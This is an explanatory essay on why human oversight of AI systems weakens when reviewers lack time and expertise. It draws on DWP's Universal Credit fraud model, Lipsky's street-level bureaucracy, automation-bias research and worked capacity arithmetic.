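# What happens to human oversight of AI when deployers lack time and expertise

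## What human oversight of AI is supposed to do

Human oversight of AI means monitoring an AI system and correcting, overruling or stopping it when it errs. Lawmakers and companies rely heavily on it as a safeguard, and the EU's AI Act requires it for systems the law classes as high-risk. The definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to give someone the job and prepare them for it, and that oversight works if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

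### A fraud flag in a benefits office

People in Britain who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance if they cannot wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, or a few hundred pounds each on average. Before payment, DWP uses a machine-learning model to score requests for fraud risk. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record DWP published in December 2025, an employee looks at all the available information on each request scored as high risk and approves or declines it. In an earlier fairness assessment with the same title (2025), DWP calls this human decision the "ultimate safeguard".

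The case involves a developer, the organisation that builds the AI system; a deployer, the organisation that uses it in its own work; and an overseer or reviewer, the person whose job is to check its outputs. DWP lists no outside company, so it is both developer and deployer, and the benefits officer is the overseer. Hospitals and councils often buy their systems from another organisation, so the people who know how the system tends to fail work for a different employer from the people who have to catch the failures.

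DWP does not tell the officer that a model sent the file or what the score was, and it mixes in requests from a random control group. This makes it hard for the officer to rely on the score, but it also means that the officer can judge the applicant but not the model. DWP approves some requests automatically, without an officer seeing them, so an officer can correct a false alarm but will not find a fraud that the model missed unless it is in the control group.

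Over three years, staff rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the model, saving less than £5 million, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. Both figures are small compared with the volume of advances. In October 2026, ministers told MPs that DWP does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The following month, the department was testing another model, which selects Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported the same assurance that staff will make all the decisions.

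### Approving, monitoring, reviewing in aggregate

The officer decides on each referred request before any money moves. Specialists call this having a human "in the loop". A person "on the loop" watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong, as an operator might when supervising a fleet of driverless cars. A person "over the loop" reviews statistics on the system's performance over weeks or months, rather than individual outputs, and can then have the system retrained, restricted or withdrawn. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies a weakness in each: case-by-case approval turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises, people monitoring a system become less alert over time, and aggregate review finds harm to individuals late.

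Aggregate review can reveal patterns that an officer reviewing one case at a time cannot see. In DWP's fairness assessment, the model was more likely to flag non-UK nationals than UK nationals, yet officers declined the flagged requests of both groups at about the same rate. For some age groups, the model raised more flags and the flags were less often right. DWP decided to retrain the model.

However, the assessment counts a flag as correct when the officer declined the request. If officers wrongly decline flagged requests, those flags still count as correct, so the aggregate check is only as reliable as the officers' individual checks.

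AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision, make human oversight harder. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who have to approve repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats approving every action in a long task as inherently impossible. Monitoring an agent then requires a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones.

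Oversight depends on how much the person can change, as well as when they look. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) model the person as an "oracle", a term from computability theory for an outside source that a program consults at certain points. They count a consultation as real only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and merely halting the program does not qualify. "Trivial monitoring" has no real consultations, as when a route planner offers one route and the driver accepts or rejects it. "Endpoint action" has exactly one, at the end, as when the driver picks from several routes. "Involved interaction" has more than one, with no fixed limit, as when driver and planner go back and forth about when to travel and whether to drive at all. All three can be described as having a human in the loop, but in trivial monitoring the person can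 only veto the output.

### The argument for oversight

Policies seldom spell out why a person at this point should make anyone safer. Written as an argument, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. The system sometimes errs, and its errors harm people.
2. A person can notice the error.
3. That person is able and willing to act on it.
4. The deployer will supply such a person.
5. Therefore harm falls.

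A good AI system rarely makes mistakes, and people who see a long run of correct outputs stop checking carefully. Errors are also hard to notice because a wrong output often looks just like a right one, and some errors, such as flagging foreign nationals disproportionately often, do not show up in any single case. A reviewer who does notice an error may lack the authority to overrule the system or expect to get in trouble for doing so.

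Deployers have to supply the person who oversees the AI, but they often adopt AI to save staff time. When HMRC, the UK tax authority, ran a crackdown on child benefit fraud, the National Audit Office found that staffing issues had contributed to one of the programme's errors, as Civil Service World reported in *HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026). Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight of AI agents is left almost entirely to users, who have almost no means of doing it.

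The losses at each step of oversight multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that staff have time to check half of a system's outputs properly, notice 60 percent of the errors in that half, and act on 80 percent of the errors they notice. They would stop 24 percent of all errors. The correct outputs they wrongly overrule, and any bias they introduce, reduce that benefit. So the conclusion can be false even when each premise is partly true.

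Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS, which flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them no longer checked, and began seizing tax refunds and wages when they didn't reply. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that a later audit found 93 percent of the system's fraud findings to be wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human reviewer took part. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the reviewers may not account for the whole gap. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that reviewers helped a great deal but still let through many false accusations.

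One common way for the argument for human oversight to break down is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. In a definition that Sterz and colleagues borrow from psychology, people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Turning one's attention to other work is sensible when a system is nearly always right, so the bias is not just laziness. But it leaves people relying on the output when the system is wrong.

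Oversight is nominal when it exists on paper but the overseer cannot, or does not, detect and correct errors. Deployers can have a reason to want nominal oversight. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that when a regulation exempts systems in which a human plays a role, organisations gain by saying they have a human in the loop and doing nothing more. The legal scholar Ben Green has similarly complained that oversight rules can lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms.

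### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and holds that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met. It also identifies which working circumstances help or hurt each condition, and three of these directly concern time and expertise.

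| Condition | What it requires of the overseer | Time pressure | Domain expertise | Exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A real way to change the outcome | Hurts | Helps | No listed effect |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the system and the situation to see a risk and know what would avert it | Hurts | Helps | Hurts |
| Self-control | The ability to choose a course of action and follow through, which includes keeping one's attention on the task | No listed effect | No listed effect | Hurts |
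| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | No listed effect | No listed effect | Hurts |

A deployer that is short of time or expertise loses knowledge and power first. An overseer with a few seconds to react to a warning may not work out what is wrong, and may not manage to press the override button if the chance lasts only a moment. An experienced doctor is more likely than a novice to recognise a wrong diagnosis. A brief shortage of time seems unlikely to affect the other two conditions, but a lasting one exhausts people, which reduces their attention and motivation too.

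The table is based on reasoning rather than measurement, and Sterz and colleagues say parts of it need considerable empirical research. They deliberately leave "enough" knowledge and "sufficient" power vague, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different amounts of each.

The benefits officer only partly fits the role of overseer. The officer can approve or decline a claim and has full access to the applicant's file, but has no information about how the model tends to behave. DWP's record lists "required training" as "N/A", which is reasonable for a tool that staff do not know they are dealing with, though they can hardly supervise a system they do not know exists. The officer protects applicants from individual bad flags, and supervision of the model itself falls to whoever runs the fairness statistics.

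### Twelve assumptions the EDPS rejects

In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The paper makes the same argument by listing twelve common assumptions about oversight and explaining why each is unsafe.

Two are about the technology: that a system will only meet the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand over to a person when a case is unusual. Seven are about how people and systems work together:

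- Automation does not influence human judgement.
- A decision is not automated if a human supervises it.
- Operators have the authority to decide.
- A human and a machine together do better.
- Operators have workable means of overriding the system.
- Explanations of a system's outputs improve oversight.
- Oversight can make up for a system's defects.

The remaining three are about the operators, who supposedly know what to do, are able to do it, and have fitting intentions.

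Much human oversight depends on the unstated assumption that the AI system will refer unusual cases to a person. A welfare system, for example, should detect when an applicant's income records conflict with the declared income and send the file to a reviewer. If nobody has built in a way to do that, the system processes the file like any other, and the reviewer never learns that it was unusual.

Several of the assumptions failed at once in Poland. Between 2014 and 2019, its employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could override the category, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade it. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against welfare recipients by matching income data.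 The EDPS says that staff could in theory stop a wrong notice but worked to targets that rewarded volume.

An external audit of VioGén, the Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the tool is good or the officers have stopped using their own judgment.

The EDPS concludes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were deciding by itself. That seems right, though the paper is a collection of failures, many from press reports and other second-hand accounts. It is good evidence of how oversight fails, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

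### Purposes other than catching errors

Someone could want human reviewers even while accepting that they catch few errors. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for putting a human in the loop, and complain that policymakers rarely say which one they have in mind. A human may be there to correct errors, take over in a breakdown, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the person it affects, be accountable for it, stand in for human values, slow things down, preserve a job, or connect the system with its users.

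Oversight can still serve some of these purposes when time and skill are short. Even an inattentive check slows a process down. Requests that DWP's model flags and an officer then approves take a median of one day longer. Oversight also keeps people employed, even if they have no hope of doing the work well.

Whether a hurried overseer can protect people's dignity depends on what respect requires. On a strong view, a decision-maker shows respect simply by being human, so a hurried one might be enough. On the more plausible view, which Crootof and colleagues also lean towards, respect depends on what the person does, such as taking account of someone's circumstances or giving them a chance to contest the decision. That takes time and some knowledge of the case.

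Nominal oversight damages accountability more than it damages the other purposes of oversight. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, which are three of their four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers themselves seem to feel when such conditions are missing. *Don't blame me* (2026) found in an experiment about a drone crash that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

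Institutions may blame them anyway. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. According to Crootof and colleagues, the ship's new navigation system had let steering control pass between stations without the helmsmen realising, and the notice showing which station was steering was too small for them to take in. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the same system to its destroyers.

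## How overloaded frontline workers use discretion

Long before AI reached benefits offices, political scientists studied caseworkers, teachers and police officers who had more cases than they could handle properly, and found that they took similar shortcuts despite their very different jobs. So when an institution blames an overseer for missing an error, there is reason to doubt its assumption that someone else in the same position would have caught it.

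The standard account of how frontline workers use discretion is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980, expanded 2010) by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who first set out the idea in *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969). His "street-level bureaucrats" are public workers who deal with people in person and have substantial discretion, meaning room to choose among permissible courses of action in a particular case. They include teachers, police officers, social workers, public defenders and lower-court judges.

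### Why rules leave room to choose

Low-ranking officials can have so many rules that they must choose which ones to apply. In the welfare departments Lipsky describes, the regulations were encyclopedic and changed constantly, so nobody could follow more than the basics. Similarly, police officers could not arrest everyone they saw breaking a law.

Shorter and clearer rules would not remove workers' discretion. Some situations are too complicated for instructions, such as when a police officer walks into a fight. In others, the public wants a human response, such as when a judge considers the unusual circumstances of an offence. Lipsky adds that discretion improves workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that solving their problem depends on the worker.

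Chang and Brewer (2022) point out that in Lipsky's original account, discretion came from officials coping with the dilemmas of the job rather than pursuing their own values.

A reviewer told to check an AI system's output and override it where appropriate is in much the same position. Nobody can list in advance every way the output might be wrong. If they could, they would build the list into the system and would not need the reviewer.

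### Five conditions of the work

Lipsky names five conditions that these jobs usually share: too few resources, demand that grows with supply, vague or conflicting goals, performance that is hard to measure, and clients who cannot go elsewhere.

The resource frontline workers lack most is time. In one court, an observer found that 72 percent of cases took a minute or less. Legal aid lawyers with 80 to 100 clients might be actively working for about a dozen of them.

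Hiring more people helps less than one would hope. Lipsky compares public services to the Long Island Expressway, where each new lane attracted more drivers until the traffic jam returned. When a new caseworker joins an office, everyone's official caseload falls, but each worker still handles as many active cases as before, so the office serves more people without giving each of them more time. A deployer that hires a second AI reviewer can either check each output more carefully or put more cases through the system, and it will probably put more cases through if it adopted the system to save money.

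Goals conflict because an office has to treat people as individuals and also get through the queue. Lipsky cites a study of criminal courts in which judges came to treat clearing their caseload as an end in itself. Good performance is also hard to measure. A training scheme that finds work for 40 percent of its trainees might be excellent or poor, depending on how many would have found work anyway. The rate at which reviewers override an AI system, such as VioGén in Spain, is hard to interpret for the same reason. Managers therefore count what they can, such as arrests made or cases closed, which makes careful reviewers look slow.

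Finally, people who need benefits can't go to a different benefits office. Lipsky observes that some of them would go without food if they didn't apply. An office loses little by disappointing these clients, and they have little influence on how its staff understand the job. People whose cases go through an AI system may have even less influence, since they may not know that a person reviews its output.

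### Routines that become policy

Lipsky's best-known claim is that the routines workers invent to cope with their workload are, in effect, the policy. Legislators and senior officials write the general rules, but frontline workers determine what the public receives through many small decisions.

Boston's housing inspectors had to make repeated attempts to reach tenants who complained about their housing, but could drop a case after three failed visits. An inspector could therefore avoid a case by telephoning when the tenant was likely to be out or by visiting at the wrong time. Tenants whose cases were dropped this way got no inspection, even though the city's official policy was to inspect. In New York, seven welfare centres cut their acceptance rate for new cases by 17 percent by scrutinising applications more closely and requiring more paperwork.

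The same reasoning applies to oversight of AI. If a hospital requires doctors to review every AI-written note, but they read only the first few lines before signing, then that is the hospital's oversight policy in practice.

### Forms of coping and their counterparts in AI review

Coping refers to the habits overloaded workers use to keep up with demand. Some habits reduce the work, and others change how workers think about the job or the clients, so that they are less bothered by the gap between what they should do and what they can do.

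Rationing is the most direct way for overloaded workers to use their discretion. A New York welfare office shut its doors at noon because it already had as many Medicaid applicants as its staff could process that day. Agencies also ration less openly by making people wait, refusing to take complaints by telephone, or not telling people what they could ask for. A person reviewing AI outputs can ration by opening only the ones that look odd. This is reasonable if errors look odd, but a fluent summary of a patient's history with one wrong diagnosis in it looks normal, so the reviewer catches only the errors that are easy to spot.

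A deployer can ration too, for instance by requiring anyone who wants a human to reconsider an automated decision to fill in a long form. A small number of requests may not mean that the system works well, as the deployer might assume, because people often don't express a need until there is somewhere to take it. Lipsky notes that barely 1 percent of residents in a Detroit survey said they needed a lawyer for a domestic matter, yet about 40 percent of the clients of legal aid and neighbourhood law offices had first come for help with one.

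Routine processing is harder to recognise as a shortcut because it looks like thoroughness. Carl Hosticka studied how legal aid lawyers, who saw themselves as champions of the underdog, interviewed their clients. In an average interview of 35 minutes, the lawyers interrupted the client 10.4 times, while the client interrupted them 3.8 times, and 94 percent of what the lawyers said served to control the topic. They were filling in forms designed for the usual kinds of case, and they steered clients back to the form when clients tried to tell the story their own way.

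The lawyers asked only about the usual problems, so those were the only ones they heard about, which seemed to confirm that the form was adequate. A checklist for reviewing AI outputs can fail in the same way. For example, a reviewer of automated benefit decisions might have to confirm the applicant's name, the income figure and the date. If the system has applied the wrong rule to a correct income figure, the reviewer will still tick every box, and the deployer will record that the review found no problems.

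Workers pick easy cases, or "cream", in response to being judged by results. Lipsky, as quoted by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, writes that overloaded workers often choose clients who "seem most likely to succeed in terms of bureaucratic success criteria". A reviewer with a daily target can do the same by clearing short, obvious items first. Any records of what an AI agent did over several hours will then wait until someone has to rush through them, although a mistake there may do the most damage.

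Workers can also lower their goals for the job. A public defender who can't prepare every case takes a few to trial and settles the rest as best they can. A teacher takes satisfaction in the few children who get proper attention. Doing a smaller job well is psychologically easier than doing the full job badly. A reviewer responsible for the accuracy of AI-drafted letters might come to see the job as making sure nothing embarrassing goes out. They could work hard, fix the tone of dozens of letters a day, and miss that some of them deny people money they are owed. Lipsky notes that workers hold rigidly to these private definitions of the job, because giving them up would bring the strain back.

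The book has a section on "rubber-stamping", which Lipsky defines as accepting other people's judgments to avoid making an independent assessment. He treats it as a way to save effort, alongside referring clients elsewhere and letting junior staff screen them. The judgments came from colleagues. Some judges, for example, informally left sentencing to probation officers. An AI system makes rubber-stamping especially convenient because it has an answer ready for every case.

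Workers sometimes cope by changing how they see their clients. Teachers who blame pupils' lack of motivation don't have to question their own teaching. Similarly, staff who review fraud flags all day could come to believe that people who get flagged have usually done something wrong, and become quicker to decline their claims. If the deployer counts each refusal as a correct flag, as DWP's fairness assessment did, its figures will then seem to confirm that belief.

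### Towards, away from or against the client

Overloaded workers also use discretion to help clients, although Lipsky's examples can suggest that they mainly protect themselves. *Coping During Public Service Delivery* (Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues, 2015) reviewed more than thirty years of research and sorted ways of coping by whether workers move towards, away from or against clients. Workers move towards clients when they bend or break rules for them, give priority to those in greatest need, or use their own time and money to help. They move away from clients by rationing and working by routine, and against them by applying rules rigidly or becoming aggressive.

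The review found that frontline workers often move towards clients, even under stress. This is an important correction to Lipsky's account. He had noticed workers making special efforts for a few people, but most of the coping mechanisms he described move workers away from clients.

Moving towards clients can also conceal a shortage. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on the wider research project includes questionnaire items on whether workers cut their breaks short, work on days off, or work for clients while on vacation. A person who reviews AI outputs and finishes the queue at home in the evening protects the people whose cases are in it, at least for a while. But the deployer's records will show that one person can check that many outputs, and the deployer may assume in its next plan that the reviewer can do so again.

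### How the work narrows moral judgment

In *When the State Meets the Street*, the political theorist Bernardo Zacka (2017) examines what frontline work does to the people who stay in it, drawing on his eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an antipoverty agency in the north-eastern United States. He started at the beginning of the heating-assistance season, when the office had just stopped seeing people without appointments. A man with two screaming children shouted at him. Within three hours, Zacka heard himself say that he was just doing his job. That afternoon a case manager with a free slot told him to send in anyone he thought needed to see her. He now had real discretion, and found that he could hide it by still saying he was just doing his job.

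Zacka argues that officials owe the public efficiency, fairness, responsiveness and respect, but lack the means to deliver all four fully. So they tend to narrow the job to one part. The indifferent official processes cases and stays detached. The enforcer looks for people who are cheating. The caregiver does everything possible for the person at the desk, which puts those still waiting at some disadvantage. All three can be hard-working and competent, and can follow the rules. They can still reason morally, but they stop noticing some of the questions they ought to reason about, because ethical questions "do not come with a label", as Zacka puts it.

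Three such people might respond differently to the same fraud flag on a claim with a missing document. The indifferent reviewer would confirm the flag because the document is missing. The enforcer would treat the missing document as evidence of fraud, and the caregiver would assume the claimant is having a hard time and clear the flag. A clearer rule about when to override would not help the enforcer much, because the enforcer sees nothing doubtful about the case.

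This also suggests that an employer cannot undo the damage just by reducing the workload a little, because habits formed under pressure can persist after some of that pressure is removed. Lipsky similarly says that cutting a class from thirty to twenty-five pupils would probably not change how the teacher handles discipline. Zacka thinks it helps to keep people with different outlooks in the same office, because their disagreements make everyone notice more. A reviewer working through a queue alone does not get that benefit.

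He did his fieldwork at a single agency, though he also draws on many other studies. The fieldwork is better evidence of how the narrowing happens than of how common it is.

### Why approving without checking is predictable

Suppose a reviewer receives 200 outputs a day and a proper check takes six minutes. In eight hours the reviewer can check 80, and has to clear the other 120 without a proper check. Approving an output takes a click, while overriding it means reading the file, finding a reason and perhaps explaining it to a supervisor. The supervisor can see how many outputs the reviewer has cleared, but not how carefully the reviewer checked them. A reviewer who insists on checking everything falls behind, and a replacement would have the same workload and too little time to check it all.

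So approving without checking is a predictable response to overload, not mainly a personal failing. A deployer that finds its reviewers doing this should examine their workload before looking for better reviewers.

The best support for this comes from another systematic review, *Revisiting coping mechanisms on the street-level* (2025), which found that most of frontline workers' coping behaviours are associated with organisational and environmental factors. Most were not associated with personal factors, which researchers often emphasise. These findings are only associations, and the workers were public officials rather than AI reviewers, but they are what one would expect if working conditions affect coping more than personal characteristics do. In the acknowledgments to the 2010 edition of his book, Lipsky recalls that many public workers recognised themselves in it and were relieved to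 learn that their difficulties were not necessarily their own fault.

The thesis allows for causes other than overload, however. Lipsky says he does not excuse poor service, and he thinks workers' prejudices shape their shortcuts wherever nobody is watching. Overload explains why a reviewer skips most of the files, but not why they skip one group's files more than another's.

The theory predicts that overloaded staff will choose the easiest response, which is not always approval. If they can dismiss an AI system's alerts with a click, they will tend to do so. Overseers might then appear to ignore the system in one department and obey it in another, when in both they are doing whatever is easiest.

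Lipsky also limits his claims to places where the five conditions hold. He would expect lawyers who took only four or five cases at a time to behave differently. If reviewers with plenty of time approve bad outputs as readily as overloaded reviewers do, overload is the wrong explanation, and automation bias or lack of expertise is a better one.

### Where the comparison with AI review breaks down

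Many AI reviewers are not street-level bureaucrats by the usual definition, because they never meet the people they make decisions about. Zacka excludes tax office staff who transcribe data for this reason, and would stretch the term only to emergency call operators, who at least hear the caller. A caseworker can ask a claimant why a payslip is missing, but an AI reviewer may have only the system's output and the information used to produce it.

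Working at a distance from clients removes some of what makes frontline work hard. Nobody shouts at the reviewer, and the parts of Lipsky's theory about controlling clients or avoiding assault hardly apply. The reviewer also can't react to someone's accent or clothes, which removes one reason for unfair treatment. But much of the coping that Tummers and colleagues found consists of moving towards clients, which takes effort. The reviewer has less reason to make that effort, and finds it harder, when a client appears only as a row in a table.

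Public officials also owe duties that private staff do not. Zacka ties fairness and respect to people dealing with the state as citizens who have a right to the service. He finds that the theory also applies well to non-profit contractors that depend on government money, but he leaves for-profit companies out of his book because their employees often have different motives and their managers have obligations to shareholders. Commercial reviewers may therefore have less of a public service ethos to keep them from gradually lowering their aims. Competition is a weak substitute for that ethos when the person affected, such as a job applicant rejected by an AI screening tool, isn't a customer who can go elsewhere.

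Overloaded workers do not always comply with the rules. Lipsky describes doctors in US veterans' hospitals who were not allowed to treat outpatients unless they expected to admit them. The doctors listed patients as awaiting admission and treated them anyway. When the hospitals began to allow outpatient care, one of them took 148 patients into the new programme in five months. Its list of patients awaiting admission fell from 122 to 73, and 51 people moved directly from the old list to the new programme.

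Frontline workers sometimes resist rules for less benign reasons. In 1968, the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule to racially integrate its housing projects by offering applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Staff who wanted to keep the better projects for elderly white tenants told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, and managers failed to report vacancies. Overload helped them because the office had too many applications for anyone to supervise the process properly, and files went missing.

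So a heavy workload can lead staff either to follow an AI system's recommendations or to evade them. Staff with strong views about who deserves help may use the confusion to get round the recommendations, while those without such views let them through. Behaviour also depends on opportunity. Polish job-centre advisers could overrule their profiling algorithm but seldom did, and in some services discretion has moved from frontline staff to the people who design the software. The theory is therefore better at predicting whether staff will check recommendations carefully than which way the unchecked decisions will go.

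### Police oversight under the EU's AI Act

The legal scholar Jorge Constantino (2022) applied Lipsky's ideas to the EU's AI Act while it was still a draft. His paper, *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal*, considered the draft's article on human oversight in light of the difficulties of public service organisations such as police departments. He argued that the article might not succeed there, which could ultimately harm fundamental rights. He criticised it for putting little emphasis on what overseers would be responsible for when carrying out meaningful oversight.

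Policing is a hard setting for human oversight of AI. Lipsky describes officers who often have seconds to decide and who learn to look for signs of danger in how a person walks or dresses. An officer who already suspects someone has little reason to question an AI system that flags the same person.

The final Act, adopted in 2024, addresses part of Constantino's complaint by being much more specific about who the overseers should be. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The objection about working conditions still applies, because the Act sets no maximum caseload or minimum time for a check, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. "Necessary support" could include enough time, but the article does not make this explicit.

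The draft EU AI Act required at least two people to confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, before anyone acted on it. The final Act keeps this requirement but exempts law enforcement where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

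## What happens to checking when reviewers lack time

If two people must confirm each face match, each match takes twice as much staff time as it would with one reviewer. The deployer can usually work out with simple arithmetic whether it has that time.

### A worked example of review capacity

In a hypothetical office, an AI system drafts 300 benefit decisions a day, and two reviewers each have 360 minutes to check them after breaks and meetings. Their combined 720 minutes allow 2.4 minutes per draft. A proper check, in which the reviewer opens the file and compares it with the draft, takes 12 minutes. The office's review capacity, the number of outputs its staff can check properly in a day, is therefore 60, or 20 percent of the drafts.

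Suppose that 5 percent of the drafts are wrong, which is 15 errors a day, and that a proper check catches 80 percent of errors. If the reviewers pick drafts at random, the 60 they check will contain about three errors, and they will catch 2.4 on average. The other 12.6 errors will go out. Checking every draft would take 3,600 minutes a day and require ten reviewers, who would still miss three errors a day.

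*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the general condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time one review takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers must skip some outputs or check each one less thoroughly. The office then learns only about the errors its reviewers catch. A manager who divides 2.4 corrections by 300 drafts would put the error rate at 0.8 percent, when it is 5 percent. If the volume doubles and the staff stays the same, the reviewers still catch 2.4 errors a day, so the apparent error rate falls to 0.4 percent while the errors that go out rise to 27.6 a day.

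The 80 percent catch rate is probably too high. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in them. At that rate, the two reviewers would catch at most one error a day.

Reviewers could instead spend 2.4 minutes on every draft. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) borrows a formula from search theory for the chance of finding an error within V minutes: 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an existing error. If a 12-minute check catches 80 percent of errors, κ is about 7.5 minutes, and a 2.4-minute check catches about 27 percent. Skimming every draft would therefore catch about four of the 15 errors, more than thoroughly checking one draft in five, though both approaches would miss most errors. But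 under the formula, the first minutes of a check are the most productive. If it takes three minutes to open the file and find the payslip, a skimming reviewer will catch only the errors that are visible in the draft itself.

### Savings that depend on not checking

Suppose 15 caseworkers used to decide those 300 claims by hand, at 18 minutes each. In its business case for the AI system, the office might assume that each review takes two minutes. Two reviewers could then get through all the drafts in 600 of their 720 minutes, and the office could plan to cut 13 posts. Proper checks need ten reviewers, so the office can cut only five posts without giving up those checks, eight fewer than planned.

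Many offices are already short of staff when they adopt AI. According to the Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank, one in four public sector jobs in Hawaii was vacant in late 2023, and Idaho's head of human resources was looking for ways to provide services with fewer people. An office that adopts AI because it can't fill its posts is unlikely to have eight spare reviewers. The institute also cites a survey in which more than 75 percent of workers said AI had added to their workload in at least one way.

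Lijo argues that skipping a check only postpones work. In his example, two analysts use the same AI model to draft a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves 28 minutes, but whoever later finds the wrong figures will have to spend time dealing with them.

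Claims about AI's speed often leave out the time people spend checking its output. When OpenAI announced GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, it said that leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. The GDPval paper put the speedup for GPT-5, a 2025 model, at between 1.12 and 1.39 times when it included the time for an expert to review the output and redo failed work. Lijo calculates that review time would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times even if GPT-5 had never made a mistake. A more accurate model would bring the speedup closer to that limit, but raising the limit would require faster review.

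Skipping checks can still be the right decision if errors are quick to fix. In the benefits office, a check takes 12 minutes and catches an error 4 percent of the time, so the office spends five hours checking for each error it catches. Skipping the checks therefore saves time overall only if an error that goes out takes less than five hours to put right. A wrongly refused benefit could easily take more than that between the claimant, an adviser and an appeals officer, but most of those hours don't appear in the office's budget.

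When Indiana tried to modernise applications for Medicaid and food assistance, online forms and a call centre replaced interviews with experienced caseworkers. The call centre's new staff could not keep up with millions of pages of documents. Denials rose by 50 percent. The work of correcting the mistakes fell to the remaining state employees, many of whom burned out and left. The Roosevelt Institute recounts this case from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*.

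### Attention divided between tasks

A minute of checking is less effective when the reviewer has other work to do at the same time. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions and missed some. For some participants the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it changed every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was their only task, people detected these failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was.

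*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports a closely related experiment with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The steady system caught 14 of them for half of its users and nine for the other half, leaving two or seven for people to notice. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they noticed these failures, though with so few people in each, the experiment might have missed a modest difference. After the fourth block, people whose system varied in reliability were catching more than 80 percent of its failures. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, people who had used the steady system improved but still did worse than those whose system had varied.

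The experimenters had told everyone to focus on the manual tasks while supervising the automation, so some of the neglect came from following instructions. A deployer gives much the same instruction when it asks someone to review AI outputs between phone calls. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that experts become complacent too, and that simple practice does not prevent this.

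### Vigilance over hours and months

Vigilance is the ability to stay alert for something that seldom happens. Psychologists have studied its decline since the Second World War, when radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched. People in the flight simulator who had only one task stayed efficient, so half an hour of monotony did little harm by itself, but the office's reviewers repeat the same task for six hours a day.

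Reliance can also build over a longer period. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) reports that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. When the direct-answer systems later gave wrong guidance, people were less able to detect even obvious errors. If reviewers behave the same way, a pilot of a few weeks will overestimate how well they check after a year.

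### Why people miss rare errors

The more accurate an AI system is, the less often its reviewers see an error, and people are bad at spotting things they seldom see. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people doing visual searches became much more likely to miss a target as it became rarer. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets that appear in a tenth of images or fewer. Trained radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible to this effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

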